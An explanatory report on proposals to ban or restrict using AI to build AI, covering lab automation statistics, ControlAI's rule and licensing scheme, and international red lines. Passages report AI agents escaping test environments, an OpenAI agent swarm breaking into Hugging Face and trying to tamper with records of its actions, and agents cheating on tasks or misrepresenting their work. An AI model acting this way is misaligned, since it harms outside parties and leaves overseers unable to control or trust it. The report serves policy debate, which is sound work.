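# Proposals to ban the use of AI to improve AI

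## How AI is used to build AI

Some advocacy groups, scientists, UN officials and legislators want governments to ban, or at least license, using AI systems to develop better ones. Other AI development would continue, but the proposals differ on how much AI help developers could still use.

Which activities such a rule would affect depends on how companies make frontier models, the most capable models of their time. A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Staff write programs that adjust the weights repeatedly, first on enormous amounts of text and then on tasks where a computer can check the answer, until the outputs get better. The human work consists of developing the programs and the data, and finding out which changes to them are worth making. Over the past two years, the leading companies have given a growing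 share of this work to agents, which are models with access to a computer. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, sometimes for hours.

### The work, step by step

Researchers still make most of the choices about which ideas to try, such as a new way of mixing the training data. In *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how its staff use agents, OpenAI sorted the agents' output by phase of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. People at the company still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Habit may partly explain this, since Chan, Winter and colleagues, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), cite studies in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted better than human experts which research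 ideas would work.

AI has changed coding more than any other part of AI development. This work includes writing the training programs, the tools that launch experiments and the software that keeps thousands of chips working together. At Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to company figures that Chan and colleagues cite. Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, notes that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. He calculates that if each new line is as good as an old one, coding agents alone have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. Some of his METR colleagues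 disagree.

AI also helps supply training data. Developers have relied heavily on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 there will not be enough new text to keep up even today's pace. In mathematics and programming, developers get around the shortage by having a model attempt problems and training it on whether its attempts succeed. This uses AI output to improve an AI, but few people would call it research, so it is one of the borderline cases that anyone drafting a ban has to decide whether to include.

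Researchers usually test an idea by training smaller models with and without the change and comparing them. Agents now write and launch many of these experiments and fix the ones that break. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, but its computing power also grew a great deal in that time, so agents don't explain all of the increase. Another sign that agents are helping is that attendance fell in 2026 at the office hours several OpenAI teams held for colleagues with failing experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

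The winning ideas go into a full training run, which can last three months or more. An unnoticed fault can waste much of that time, so someone has to monitor the run. OpenAI's researchers gave this job, among others, to agents much more often over the course of 2026. During and after training, staff test what the new model can do and whether it behaves well, and agents help build and run those tests. The agents are far from reliable. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging problems that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

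In one early demonstration, a single automated pipeline carried out most of the sequence. It generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. This shows that the steps can be linked, although producing a workshop paper is much easier than building a frontier model.

### Assistance, self-improvement and the closed loop

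*Automated AI research* means AI systems doing the work of developing AI, such as writing training code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. *Recursive self-improvement* is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid, accelerating rise in AI capability caused by this loop; Chan and colleagues mean years of advances compressed into months or less. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, arguing that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion".

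Better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then produces still better systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers, at running costs like today's, one frontier developer's computing power could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. Software improvements can also be used almost immediately, whereas factories take years to start producing a better chip. Progress may still not become explosive, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. Economists use growth models to try to determine which effect is stronger. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains so far fall short of the threshold for explosive progress, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close to it.

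People use the term "self-improving AI" for three different arrangements. In the science fiction version, a program edits its own workings while it runs and becomes more intelligent. The agents described above do not do this. An agent at OpenAI edits the training code for a different model, and its own weights stay the same.

The companies currently use a model to help staff build its successor. Staff decide what to work on and what to do with the results, and the model does much of the work. In a closed loop, by contrast, AI systems would pick the ideas, run the experiments, train the successor and deploy it without any human decisions. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, and concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely.

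There is no clear line between AI that helps people build AI and a closed loop in which AI improves AI without them. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed autonomously, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Someone who approves a plan in the morning and reads the results at night is still technically making the decisions. The campaign group ControlAI wants a rule against AIs improving AIs, but what such a rule would prohibit depends heavily on how much supervision makes an improvement count as human work.

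### How far automation has gone

By September 2026 OpenAI believed it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Around the same time its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay on the dangers of accelerating progress and called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

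In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

The 46% is a share of the tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent, so it depends on which tasks they chose. If they learned over the summer which jobs agents do well and handed over more of those, the rate would rise with no change in the agents. The rate would understate the improvement if they started handing over harder jobs. OpenAI warned that the mix of tasks may have shifted. The remaining 54% includes both outright failures and tasks that an agent finished after a person stepped in.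 For the September version of these statistics, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. The November comparison uses an updated method.

Success also varies widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. This unevenness limits how much research can speed up overall. If agents did half of a project instantly and the other half took as long as before, the project would finish in half the time, and further improvement in the automated half would not make it any quicker. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the bottleneck, and does not expect the overall pace of research to keep up with its task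 statistics.

OpenAI's researchers value the help of AI agents. The median researcher there used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. The increase reflects a shift to more expensive models as well as heavier use, and the figures don't measure what the agents produced. In answer to a hypothetical question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the agents. OpenAI itself says that "humans are still central to AI development", as quoted by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

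Task counts cannot show whether AI progress as a whole has sped up, the most important question for a ban. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined that question. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

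The public part of the case rests mainly on an index that combines results from many standard tests into one score. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on it have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later climb, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

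METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If that is right, a doubled pace would be about 1.2 times the old one without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but it thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best scores on its own version of the index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. That finding is a reason for caution, because a new training method can evidently produce a jump of that size while people still do nearly all the research. METR's baseline period falls almost entirely after that earlier jump, so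 the recent doubling comes on top of a pace that was already fast.

The METR study has two larger gaps. It covers tasks with clear answers and provides much less evidence about messy work, such as deciding which problem deserves a year's effort. Anthropic also redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the material could accelerate other developers. The assessment is still much better than what came before it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey, and found the sample too small and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The November evidence makes it likely that something has sped up at Anthropic, but to judge the cause, outsiders mostly have to trust METR on a number that it calls substantially uncertain.

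### Use inside the company

Nearly everything described so far took place inside the companies, some of it with models that the public could not use. A rule that applies only when a product is released would barely affect this work. Such a rule makes sense for a chatbot, because the people it might harm are mostly its users. But a developer can use a newly trained model to work on the next one, and use that one to build another, without releasing any of them, so the rule would never apply. A ban on automated AI research would therefore have to govern what developers do with their models in-house, whether or not they release them.

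The pace of progress also looks different when only released models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could suggest one sudden jump and otherwise unchanged progress. Including Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9, which no longer fits that interpretation. Existing law does little to make up for the missing information. Chan and colleagues examined mandatory reporting frameworks, including the frontier AI laws of California and New York, and concluded that they either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must measure and report.

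A company's internal use of AI can also hurt people outside the company, even if it releases nothing. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given about 1,200 internal agents cybersecurity tests to do in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done.

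For now, outsiders learn how AI companies use AI internally largely when a company gives them access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR could reach that view because Anthropic had shown it a private version of the report and other unpublished data. Anthropic also kept the right to redact what METR published about it.

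## ControlAI's rule against AIs improving AIs

The best-known proposal for a ban comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks. In October 2024 it published a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. One of the plan's conditions is "No AIs improving AIs".

### The plan around the rule

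ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, and two others with the usernames davekasten and Tolga presented the plan in *A Narrow Path* (2024) on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. They assume that AI could drive humanity extinct and ask what response would solve that problem for at least 20 years and leave the world stable, with countries acting together. One commenter went through the introduction claim by claim and found reasoning or a reliable source behind only about half of it, which the commenter guessed was normal for advocacy.

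The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, "Safety", countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to keep anyone from developing superintelligence. The rule against AIs improving AIs belongs to this phase. Phase 1, "Stability", would add international institutions so that the national laws don't collapse when states compete or a rogue group tries to build superintelligence anyway. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", researchers would learn to measure intelligence and predict what an AI system will be able to do, and engineers would use that knowledge to build very capable AI that stays under human control.

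In a podcast interview later that month, Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti explained the choice of 20 years. He said that choosing a specific number made the authors ask whether the measures together would hold for that long, instead of settling for measures that help a little. He also thinks governments are slow, and that new institutions and a new science could easily take most of two decades. He estimated that superintelligence would arrive in 3 to 15 years if nobody intervened. Other AI development would continue during the 20 years, and he expects AI to automate most labour even without superintelligence.

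"No AIs improving AIs" is one of four safety conditions. Another is that an AI system must not be able to break out of the environment its developer runs it in. Miotti's example was OpenAI's o1 model, which was given a broken hacking exercise in a 2024 test. The model got administrator access to the machine hosting the exercise, started a new environment and solved the exercise there. The plan also rules out "unbounded" AI, meaning AI whose developers cannot say in advance what it will be unable to do. Miotti wants AI developers to meet a standard similar to that of engineers, who know how much weight a bridge will carry before they build it. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already comes close because it can output only protein structures. The fourth condition is a cap on general intelligence. ControlAI later worded this as a rule that AI must not surpass human intelligence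 in general tasks.

### Why the plan includes the rule

Miotti calls the rule a necessary condition, because AI systems that can improve AI could undo every other limit. For example, a regulator might test a model, find that it can't help anyone make a biological weapon, and let the developer use it. If the developer then has the model build a better one, the test results don't apply to the successor and the regulator has to start again. Regulators have time to do that when people do the research, but Miotti worries that AI systems would produce successors faster than anyone can study them. He argues that people understand even the current systems poorly, so they would have little chance of keeping up with a rapid series of new ones.

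Limits on computing power have a similar weakness. Miotti points out that developers can get better performance from the same amount of computing power, for example by better balancing a model's size against the amount of its training data. OpenAI's o1 gained much of its ability by using more computing power when answering questions, which a limit on training would miss. Each such discovery makes a fixed limit less useful, and AI systems that made them quickly could make it useless within a few years. One commenter on LessWrong considered this the plan's main weakness, because governments can't easily stop progress in algorithms by regulating and monitoring large data centres. The rule against AIs improving AIs addresses this problem more directly than the rest of the plan, but it may be hard to enforce. Someone looking for a better algorithm may need much less hardware than someone training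 a frontier model, and inspectors would find that harder to detect.

Miotti's argument depends on speed. If AI makes research somewhat faster while staff still choose the projects and test the results, a regulator can keep up by hiring more people, but it can't keep up with a closed loop that produces a new generation of AI every few weeks. The argument is therefore much stronger for banning the closed loop than for banning all AI assistance, and the wording of the rule has to separate the two.

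### Found systems

A rule against AIs improving AIs could easily cover ordinary software, because programmers have used programs to improve other programs for decades, and people call some of those programs AI. ControlAI therefore coined the term *found system* for an AI produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written line by line.

GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT in 2024, is a found system. OpenAI's staff wrote the training program, but nobody chose the individual weights. A traditional chess program is not a found system, because its programmers specify how many points a queen is worth and how many moves ahead to look. If it plays badly, they can read the code to find out why. Miotti draws the line here because people can inspect and limit software they designed, but have no good way to know in advance what a found system will be able to do.

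The rule would forbid found systems from improving other found systems. Training a model would remain legal, because the training program is code that people wrote. ChatGPT could still fix bugs in a shop's website, because the website isn't a found system. A harder case is a model that improves a training program. The program is ordinary code, but the only reason to improve it is to get a better found system. Gus Docker, who interviewed Miotti, asked about almost exactly this case, and Miotti answered by placing it among several others.

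| Case | Miotti's answer in October 2024 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 helps considerably with the development of GPT-5 | Forbidden; this is the clear case |
| An OpenAI researcher has a language model write code, then uses the code to improve OpenAI's systems | A matter of degree; courts would settle the edge cases |
| Nvidia uses AI to design chips | Allowed |
| An AI transcribes and reviews a meeting about AI development | Allowed |
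| People improve an AI themselves | Allowed |
| People use handwritten code to optimise other handwritten code | Allowed |

The exemption for chips makes sense if the danger is how fast AI improves. Better chips also lead to better AI, but a new chip takes years to reach a data centre, which gives a regulator time to react.

The word "considerably" is a bigger problem. Miotti said that the danger grows with the amount of work that people delegate to a machine they don't understand, which is plausible but doesn't set a limit that a company could follow. In the same answer he described the policy as a ban on full recursive self-improvement, which is a much weaker rule than a ban on considerable help. OpenAI and Anthropic would both comply with the weaker rule today, because their staff still set priorities and decide what to train, but both would violate a ban on considerable help, given how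 much of their research work agents now do.

Miotti noted in 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI were already using their current systems to speed up the engineers working on the next ones. He also recalled that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had once called recursive self-improvement so dangerous that OpenAI would never do it. In 2024 a company could have obeyed a strict version of the rule by giving up some fairly modest coding assistants, but obeying it now would mean reorganising most of the company's work.

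Miotti wanted to require companies to have protocols that prevent recursive self-improvement and to teach their employees that it is dangerous. He doesn't trust voluntary restraint, because competition and accidents can defeat good intentions, so he wanted the plan's conditions to be compulsory. He compared them to liability law, which gives developers a reason to prevent harm by making them pay for it. ControlAI specified the sanctions in a later brief.

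### The dispute on LessWrong

One commenter on the plan thought the rule wasn't worth including. The commenter thought it guards against few dangers that the other conditions miss, or guards against them badly. They also thought it would be too unpopular to enact, or too weak to be useful if it were watered down enough to pass. They preferred a version of the plan with a lower "safety tax", meaning the burden that safety measures add to AI development. That version would keep the other three conditions and rely more on reactive policy.

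ControlAI asked in reply whether the critic still found the condition too onerous after reading the Phase 0 policy that enforces it. ControlAI said the definition of found systems limits the rule to AI that comes from mathematical optimisation and excludes AI and other code written by humans. The policy would therefore apply to "a very small subset of all AI activities" and leave most harmless software alone. Another reader then asked whether the definition covers nearly all useful AI systems today, including ChatGPT, because their weights come from optimisation methods such as gradient descent, the standard way to adjust weights in small steps. If so, the reader wrote, the rule is still fairly onerous.

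The reader is right about the definition. Almost everything now called AI is a found system, including chatbots, image generators and AlphaFold. The definition exempts compilers, spreadsheets and old chess programs, but few people would have expected a ban on AI research to cover those. ControlAI's reply therefore greatly overstates how much the definition exempts.

Still, the rule need not be onerous for most people. It would forbid only one thing that found systems do, and ChatGPT could still draft letters, explain tax forms or write code for a bank. Very few of its users are building AI. ControlAI's "very small subset" is therefore a fair description of the rule, although nearly all the narrowing comes from the word "improving" rather than "found systems".

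The rule would heavily burden the companies that do build AI, whose researchers value their agents highly. Supporters of the ban can reasonably reply that this is its purpose, and that a ban which didn't burden frontier developers wouldn't slow them down. But that reply also means ControlAI can't present the burden on these companies as small.

The critic's strongest remaining objection is that the rule would be either too unpopular or too weak. ControlAI's answer addresses which software the rule covers, but the objection is about how much help the rule allows. A strict limit would take coding agents away from the richest companies in the industry, which would fight it. A loose one would let a company automate nearly everything as long as someone approved a plan first. A workable limit may exist in between, but the word "considerably" doesn't specify it.

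The critic's other complaint, that the rule adds little to the remaining conditions, is less convincing. A regulator may learn that a system breaches a cap on intelligence only when the dangerous system already exists, whereas the rule against AIs improving AIs applies to the development process and could take effect earlier. It is also strange to object to this rule because of its cost but keep the condition against unbounded AI. Miotti said in the interview that setting reliable bounds on a general-purpose system is possible in principle but that nobody had done it. Applied strictly, that condition would have taken ChatGPT off the market, while the rule against AIs improving AIs would only have kept OpenAI from using it to build the next model.

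### The licensing scheme of 2025

ControlAI then turned the conditions into a proposal for a regulator, set out in a short brief called *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The brief is part of ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan, a programme for taking proposals straight to lawmakers and officials. Several governments had set up AI safety institutes to study advanced systems. ControlAI wants to turn these institutes into independent regulators that can enforce rules. They would issue three kinds of licence.

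A developer would need a training licence to train any model using more than 10^25 FLOP, a measure of the total arithmetic in a training run. To get one, the developer would have to submit a detailed plan for managing the risks, including procedures for shutting down a system that proves too dangerous.

Cloud companies and data centres would need a compute licence if their hardware can perform more than 10^17 FLOP per second. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common choice for AI training in 2024, can do that, so the limit would apply to quite small facilities. Licence holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. The two thresholds fit together reasonably well, since a data centre just under the limit would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years running nonstop at full speed, to reach 10^25 FLOP. In principle, ten such centres working together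 could do it in about four months without needing compute licences, although the developer would still need a training licence.

Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need an application licence. Approval would be automatic if the application doesn't make the model significantly more capable. A customer-service chatbot would presumably qualify, while a company that turned a licensed model into a much stronger autonomous agent would need a review.

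The brief turns the four conditions from 2024 into prohibitions, which also apply to models below the licensing thresholds. This matters for automated AI research because an agent doesn't have to be enormous to write training code or launch experiments. If the rule applied only above the thresholds, a developer could avoid it by using many copies of a model trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. But the prohibition also reaches far beyond frontier developers. If ControlAI means the wording literally, a student who uses a small model to improve another small model would break it.

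If a developer breaks a prohibition, the regulator could take away its licences, delete its AI systems and pursue it criminally. ControlAI doesn't specify fines or prison terms. Deletion would probably worry a frontier developer most, since a company that used AI to build a better model would lose that model. Small developers may not have a licence, so the regulator could only delete their systems or prosecute them, which would be severe for a student project. An AI Safety Board, advised by a scientific group, would set the thresholds and could order shutdowns.

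ControlAI presented almost the same scheme to the US government in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), submitted on 14 March when the White House was collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan. It asked Congress to make the US AI Safety Institute a permanent agency, preferably outside the Commerce Department, and to rename it the AI Security Institute. Commissioners from both parties would run the agency, as they do the Securities and Exchange Commission, and fees from AI companies could pay for it. Applicants for an application licence would also have to declare their product's purpose and sector, so that nobody could get a general-purpose model approved in one lightly regulated sector and then sell it in all the others.

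ControlAI also argues for the rule more directly in the comments than in the brief. It cites public statements by frontier developers that they intend to hand much of their research over to AI once they can automate it, and argues that after that, no company or country would control what happens. The comments do not include the brief's sanctions, perhaps because ControlAI was writing for an administration that wanted American dominance in AI. ControlAI began its argument with the kinds of AI that the United States could still build safely, such as tools for cancer research and national security, and then turned to the dangers.

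### How the wording changed

The rule's wording became broader between 2024 and 2025. In the interview, Miotti limited it to found systems improving found systems. The brief says "AI systems should not improve or develop other AI systems", followed by "particularly those not directly written by humans". "Particularly" turns the old limit into an emphasis, so read literally, the rule also applies to handwritten AI, which ControlAI had told its LessWrong critic it would exempt. The brief also drops "considerably", so even slight help would count, and "develop" extends the rule to building new systems from scratch. In the March 2025 comments, ControlAI kept this wording and added that the purpose is to prevent "runaway AI development that humans cannot control".

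Both documents also contain a much narrower version of the rule, in which ControlAI lists prohibiting "autonomous self-improvement" among the regulator's tasks. An agent that writes code for a researcher at Anthropic isn't improving itself, and it isn't working autonomously in any strong sense. Nearly everything that frontier developers do now could therefore be defended as legal under the narrow wording and prohibited under the broad one.

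It is also unclear whether the rule would forbid the ability to improve AI or the act of doing so. ControlAI lists it among "prohibited capabilities", but the rule's wording describes what AI systems do. Banning the ability would make every good coding model illegal, including those used only for banking software. Banning only the act would require the regulator to monitor how people use models and to decide who is responsible when one company uses another company's model to do the forbidden work. The sanctions in the brief apply to "a developer", which could mean either company.

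These are short documents for officials, so they can omit definitions that a bill would need. The broader wording may only simplify the 2024 policy for readers who had never heard of found systems. Still, officials who read only the brief would get a different rule from the one Miotti described, and that rule would be easier to attack.

Vague definitions were also among the first problems that Giftson T (2025) tried to fix in *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, a critique of the plan's six policies written for a short research competition in June 2025. He concluded that the policies on AI capabilities are not technically sound and that states need more incentives to sign up. His remedy was stricter than ControlAI's plan. He wanted a moratorium on developing general AI systems until researchers have better tools for analysing them, and oversight that begins with chip manufacturing. He thought that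 even these measures could not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. A competition entry is modest evidence, but it shows that a critic can find the plan's wording too vague and still want a broader ban.

### What ControlAI asks for in 2026

ControlAI's main demand is now a ban on developing superintelligence itself, which it makes on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*. Miotti (2026) argued for a treaty in June, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. In September, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he called on governments to act before another warning shot. In Canada, ControlAI wants the government to negotiate a "trust but verify" regime with the same aim, and has won the support of members of several parties and of the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

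ControlAI (2026) reported that by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, and had built a coalition of more than 110 British lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as a national security threat. Being briefed or joining the coalition doesn't mean endorsing a rule against AIs improving AIs, so these figures don't settle the dispute with the LessWrong critic over whether such a rule would be too unpopular.

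The change is one of emphasis, since the 2024 plan was already meant to prevent superintelligence and the rule was a means to that end. ControlAI is still interested in the rule. Another podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)*, includes a chapter of about seven minutes on controlling recursive self-improvement. But the rule is no longer the campaign's main demand. An obvious political reason is that a lawmaker can understand a ban on superintelligence in one sentence, while a ban on AIs improving AIs requires an explanation of how companies build AI.

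ControlAI has also argued, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, that policies which do not directly target superintelligence will predictably fail to address the worst risks. It was criticising proposals to ban new data centres in a single country, which would leave companies free to pursue superintelligence by other means. The same argument could apply to the 2024 rule, which doesn't mention superintelligence. But the rule comes closer to targeting superintelligence than a data-centre ban does, because companies expect to reach it through automated research.

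A ban on superintelligence alone would leave a gap that the older rule was meant to close. A company could automate all of its research and stay within the law until a regulator decided that one of its systems had become too intelligent. Miotti said in 2024 that nobody has a scientific measure of intelligence and that developers can't predict exactly what a model will be able to do before they train it. If he is right, the regulator might not learn that a company had broken the ban until the superintelligence existed. A workable ban on superintelligence would need an earlier limit, and an obvious candidate is a limit on how much of its own research a company may hand over to AI.

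## International red lines and treaty proposals

A national limit on automated research would apply only to companies in that country, so several groups have proposed international limits. Scientists, campaigners and the UN's human rights chief have explicitly asked for restrictions on self-improvement. Two longer plans would limit the computing power that developers need to make better models, and one of them would also ban much of the research, but neither contains a rule against self-improvement.

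### The Beijing red line

In March 2024, seven months before ControlAI published its plan, AI scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They agreed on five *red lines*, which are behaviours or capabilities that no AI system may ever have. One of the five, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), prohibits any AI system from being able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This includes "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so a model that trained its own successor without permission would cross the line even if its own weights stayed the same.

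A developer would still be allowed to have agents write the training code, run the experiments and train the next model, as long as people explicitly approve the work and help with it. The scientists didn't specify whose approval counts, so the developer's own staff could give it. They also didn't specify how much a single approval can cover, so it could cover one experiment or a year of work by thousands of agents. These omissions matter much more now than in early 2024, when agents could do hardly any research by themselves. Anthropic now reports that AI completes about a quarter of its research and development work with only high-level supervision.

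Requiring "assistance" is stricter than requiring "approval". If a manager approved a project and the agents then trained a new model with no further human involvement, the project would have approval but no assistance. Read literally, the red line forbids this. But the scientists didn't say how much help is enough, so a company could argue that restarting a crashed program counts.

The words "able to" could make the rule much stricter. A developer that always asks its staff for approval would still break the rule if its agents could proceed without that approval. Agents that can escape their test environment, as OpenAI's did before the Hugging Face break-in, might also be able to start an unapproved training run. On this reading, a developer would have to show that its agents can't get around the approval process, and some of today's frontier models would probably fail that test.

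Other parts of the statement support the strict reading. IDAIS put the burden on developers to show through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the red lines. Another red line forbids systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about their ability to cross the others. Without that rule, a model could get approval by hiding what it can do. But a company that wanted to keep automating its research would choose the lenient reading, and the text does not clearly rule it out.

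The statement is not binding, but its signatories proposed ways to enforce it. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and access to global markets would depend on whether a country's rules pass an international audit. A country that let its companies cross the red lines could then lose foreign customers. This would put pressure on a small exporter, but probably much less on the United States or China, whose developers have huge markets at home.

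### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly. They urged governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The campaign's launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates. The total has since passed 300.

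The text they signed does not list any red lines and does not mention self-improvement. The organisers give possible examples in an FAQ, one of which would prohibit "AI systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". They credit this example to Chinese and American scientists, but say that the campaign does not endorse any specific red line, and they leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

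The example is weaker than the Beijing wording. It omits "assistance", so a fully closed loop would be legal once someone authorised it. The word "significantly" exempts small improvements, although a long series of them can add up to a large one. The example also conflicts with the campaign's own definition of a red line, a prohibition on something too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances", because it permits self-improvement as soon as a person agrees to it. The organisers' example for nuclear weapons does fit the definition, because it would never let an AI decide to launch them.

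The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was easier to sign because it left its list of red lines open. Its signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Both companies are automating their research as fast as they can. Their staff can consistently sign a call for limits in general, but would struggle to sign one that forbade their company's main project. The large number of signatures is therefore good evidence that people want some international rules for AI, but not that they want a rule against self-improvement.

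The organisers report that they have since held six workshops in five countries, and that the same six kinds of risk came up every time. One is loss of control over AI, which would presumably include self-improvement. The organisers say that participants raised the six risks independently, but the same campaign convened all the workshops, which makes the agreement less striking.

They also cite treaties that most countries adopted without the largest military powers, such as the 1997 ban on landmines. That precedent doesn't help much here, because a landmine ban reduces the number of landmines in each country that joins, even if its neighbours don't. If a hundred countries without a frontier developer banned automated AI research, the amount of it would hardly change.

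When The Next Web published *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) in September, the deadline was less than four months away and no agreement existed. In November, governments, researchers and several of the largest AI companies backed a declaration in Paris. According to Teige's *Finland's AI Safety Push* (2026), they pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. These pledges are useful, but they don't prevent a company from automating all of its research.

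### Türk's appeal and the leaders' call

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has made the most direct appeal on self-improvement by any senior UN official. On 7 September 2026 he told the UN Human Rights Council that he shared industry insiders' fear that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. He asked countries that host AI or are part of its supply chains to agree on red lines, and called for independent verification, as Katanich reports in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*. A week later he wrote to governments and AI developers, according to the Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026).

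According to Brakel (2026), *We must pressure AI companies*, Türk urged countries to press companies to limit their use of recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. Mark Brakel directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The limit on self-improvement was probably not the letter's main demand. The UN's own news summary, which Global Issues reprinted as *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), covers incident reporting, checks on what AI systems can do and human rights reviews, but not self-improvement.

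Türk is in effect asking for a *moratorium*, a ban or limit that lasts until a date or until stated conditions are met. The condition here is that the safety research is finished, but Brakel's short account doesn't say who would decide that. If the companies decide, they could declare the research finished whenever it suits them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all", and his company continues to automate its research. To be useful, such a moratorium needs a test that someone outside the companies can apply.

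Türk wrote in his letter that no company should decide alone which risks everyone else has to accept. A company makes that decision alone when its own staff approve its AI's self-improvement, which the lenient reading of the Beijing red line would allow. Someone who accepts Türk's principle should therefore want a public body to give the approval.

On 21 September, 22 political leaders issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They represent 20 countries and the European Commission, and include the German chancellor and the prime ministers of Canada, Australia and Singapore. The statement stayed open to other leaders, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries the next day. The Finnish list includes neither the United States nor China, where the leading developers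 are based.

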